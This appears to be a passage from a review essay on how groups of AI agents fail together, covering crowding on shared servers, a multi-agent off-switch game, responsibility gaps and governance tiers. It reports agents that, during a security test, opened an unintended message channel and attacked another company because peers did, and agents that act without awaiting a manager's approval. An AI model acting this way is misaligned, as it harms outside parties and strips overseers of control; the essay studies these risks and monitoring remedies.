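
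These results support the optimists more than the sabotage does, because Mythos 5, one of the most capable models tested, was the best at both sharing facts and detecting lies. But even groups of Mythos 5 agents made the wrong choice about 15% of the time, whereas a single informed agent would almost never have done so.

### Why copies fail together

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, as the deadlocked philosophers in DPBench did. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. The shared name was harmless, but in another experiment, agents competing for a limited system all sent it requests at a very high rate. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

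*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies this problem with two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents each have one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A can complete six jobs and server B two, so the group can finish eight. An outdated status report lists A as unavailable, but every agent also sees a record that A has just completed a job.

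If all nine agents choose A, only six jobs finish and B goes unused. This also serves each agent's own user poorly, because an agent has a 6 in 9 chance at A but would be certain to succeed if it alone switched to B. With four of the five models tested, nearly all valid requests went to A. Telling two of the models how many jobs remained didn't solve the problem.

The agents had identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices, so each chose A with the same probability. Choosing A about 74% of the time would complete the most jobs, 7.4 on average, but these models chose A almost every time. Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

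| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns used the same set of numbers, and Sol and Gemini each sent nearly the same overall share of requests to A in both. The improvement came from giving members of the same group different numbers, which led them to make different choices. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers. Haiku did spread out when given a rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and everyone else to A. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A designer can therefore get most of the benefit of a coordinator from a simple convention, as long as somebody hands out the numbers and the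 model follows the rule.

Crowding onto A matters only when A can't handle the demand in time. Crowding wasted nothing when there were six jobs instead of nine, or when agents had one more round to submit them. The same tendency could matter far more if the shared choice were harmful. Anderson describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents found an unintended way to exchange messages during a security test and attacked another company. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it supports Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a different model, preferably from a different family, because a copy of the same model may share the weakness it is supposed to detect.

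Anderson also warns that fixing one kind of group failure can make another worse. An agent trained to follow its group may join in when the group does something harmful, but one trained to resist the group may fight over its own instructions, as the three programmers did.

### Whether people can stop a group

When agents go wrong together, people need to be able to correct them. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or reject the action. As in the assistance game, waiting helps when the agent is uncertain, but it also carries a risk because the person may make a mistake.

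*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) calculates when the advantage of waiting for a person's decision outweighs the disadvantage. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how often the person chooses badly. The agent waits if μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide for itself.

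Two agents that would each wait if acting alone may not wait when the other is present. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives the example of two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. The table shows each system's expected gain, with system 1's first.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
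| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 does better by waiting, getting 5 instead of 4. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change, so both waiting is an equilibrium. But if system 1 expects system 2 to act, it does better by acting too, getting 3 instead of 2. Both acting is therefore also an equilibrium, and each system's suspicion that the other will act is enough to keep both acting.

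In the published paper's main example, acting is the only stable outcome. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Running both splits the budget, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Since 0.48 is just below 0.5, each agent would wait if the other campaign were off.

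If the second campaign is already running, however, the first agent expects adding its own to raise the value by 0.38 on average. Its uncertainty about this change is also smaller, so it would wait only if the expected gain were 0.16 or less. It launches without approval, because waiting would let the manager run only the campaign the agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way.

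Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the values of the actions add up, agents that would wait alone will also wait together, however many there are. In that case, the other agents' choices don't affect what an agent's own action contributes. Values rarely add up this way when agents share a budget or a computer, because one agent's action uses up what another needs.

The failures in the paper involve two agents that choose at the same moment and can't communicate. Communication might let them agree to wait. The failures also depend on the agents having the power to override the manager. If the advertising system blocked any campaign that lacked approval, neither agent could act first, whatever it expected of the other. Designers who can build such a block don't have to rely on the agents' willingness to wait.

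### Who answers for the harm

If nobody stops a group in time, people will want to know who is responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that under certain conditions no way of dividing responsibility among individual people and AI agents can satisfy four rules:

- Only those who helped cause the harm may bear responsibility.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the harm.
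- At least one party must bear a substantial share.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop, as when a doctor reviews an agent's advice and the agent then adjusts to the doctor's response. An agent's autonomy is the share of its actions that fall outside human approval multiplied by the share of its beliefs that its supervisor can't infer. If the least autonomous agent in the loop scores 0.7, there are some outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 30%. Three parties can then bear at most 90% of the responsibility between them, and the remaining 10% belongs to nobody. In a loop of three, this gap appears when the lowest autonomy score exceeds two thirds.

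Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples mostly fall below this threshold. Their hospital system scores 0.175 and their financial trading system 0.621, while their example from government has no loop. Only a hypothetical, more autonomous version of the trading system exceeds the threshold. They also ran 3,000 simulations, which confirm that the mathematics is consistent but, as they say, don't test whether it describes real systems.

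The rule about foresight is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose Ben, with no AI involved, knowingly takes a 10% risk of breaking the shared computer, and it breaks. The rule limits his share of the responsibility to 10%, and since nobody else contributed, the other 90% belongs to no one. Most people would simply hold Ben responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a full division is always possible below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the parties' chances of foreseeing the harm add up to at least 100%, which isn't true in Ben's case. So the conflict comes partly from the rules and not only from autonomous AI.

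The proof also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, so it leaves out the company that installed the agents, which could have prevented the harm by not installing them. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible for harm its members caused together. Courts already do something similar when they let a victim claim the full amount from any one of several defendants. The theorem therefore better supports deciding in advance who is responsible for a whole system than concluding that nobody can be.

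### Where one organisation's control ends

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) considers who can prevent such failures. Gradient Institute wrote the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026 without committing the government to any policy. The report divides systems into three tiers by how much common governance the agents have.

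| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | Agents that process claims inside one company |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules | Agents in a shared marketplace |
| Open environments | No central authority | Agents that meet on the open internet |

Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to identify its tier, find controls that suit that tier's risks, and decide whether to deploy the agents. If it deploys them, it should keep governing them while they run and recognise which risks it can't control alone. Each successive tier adds new kinds of failure, and more of the remedies depend on shared rules and public infrastructure.

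The remedies that worked best in these experiments mostly belong to the first tier. One company can name a safety lead, give its agents different numbers or block unapproved actions. In a marketplace, the participants would have to agree on who may do these things. Reid and colleagues don't directly analyse dealings between private people's agents, but if Ana's delegate met a stranger's on the open internet, neither user could appoint a lead with authority over both agents.
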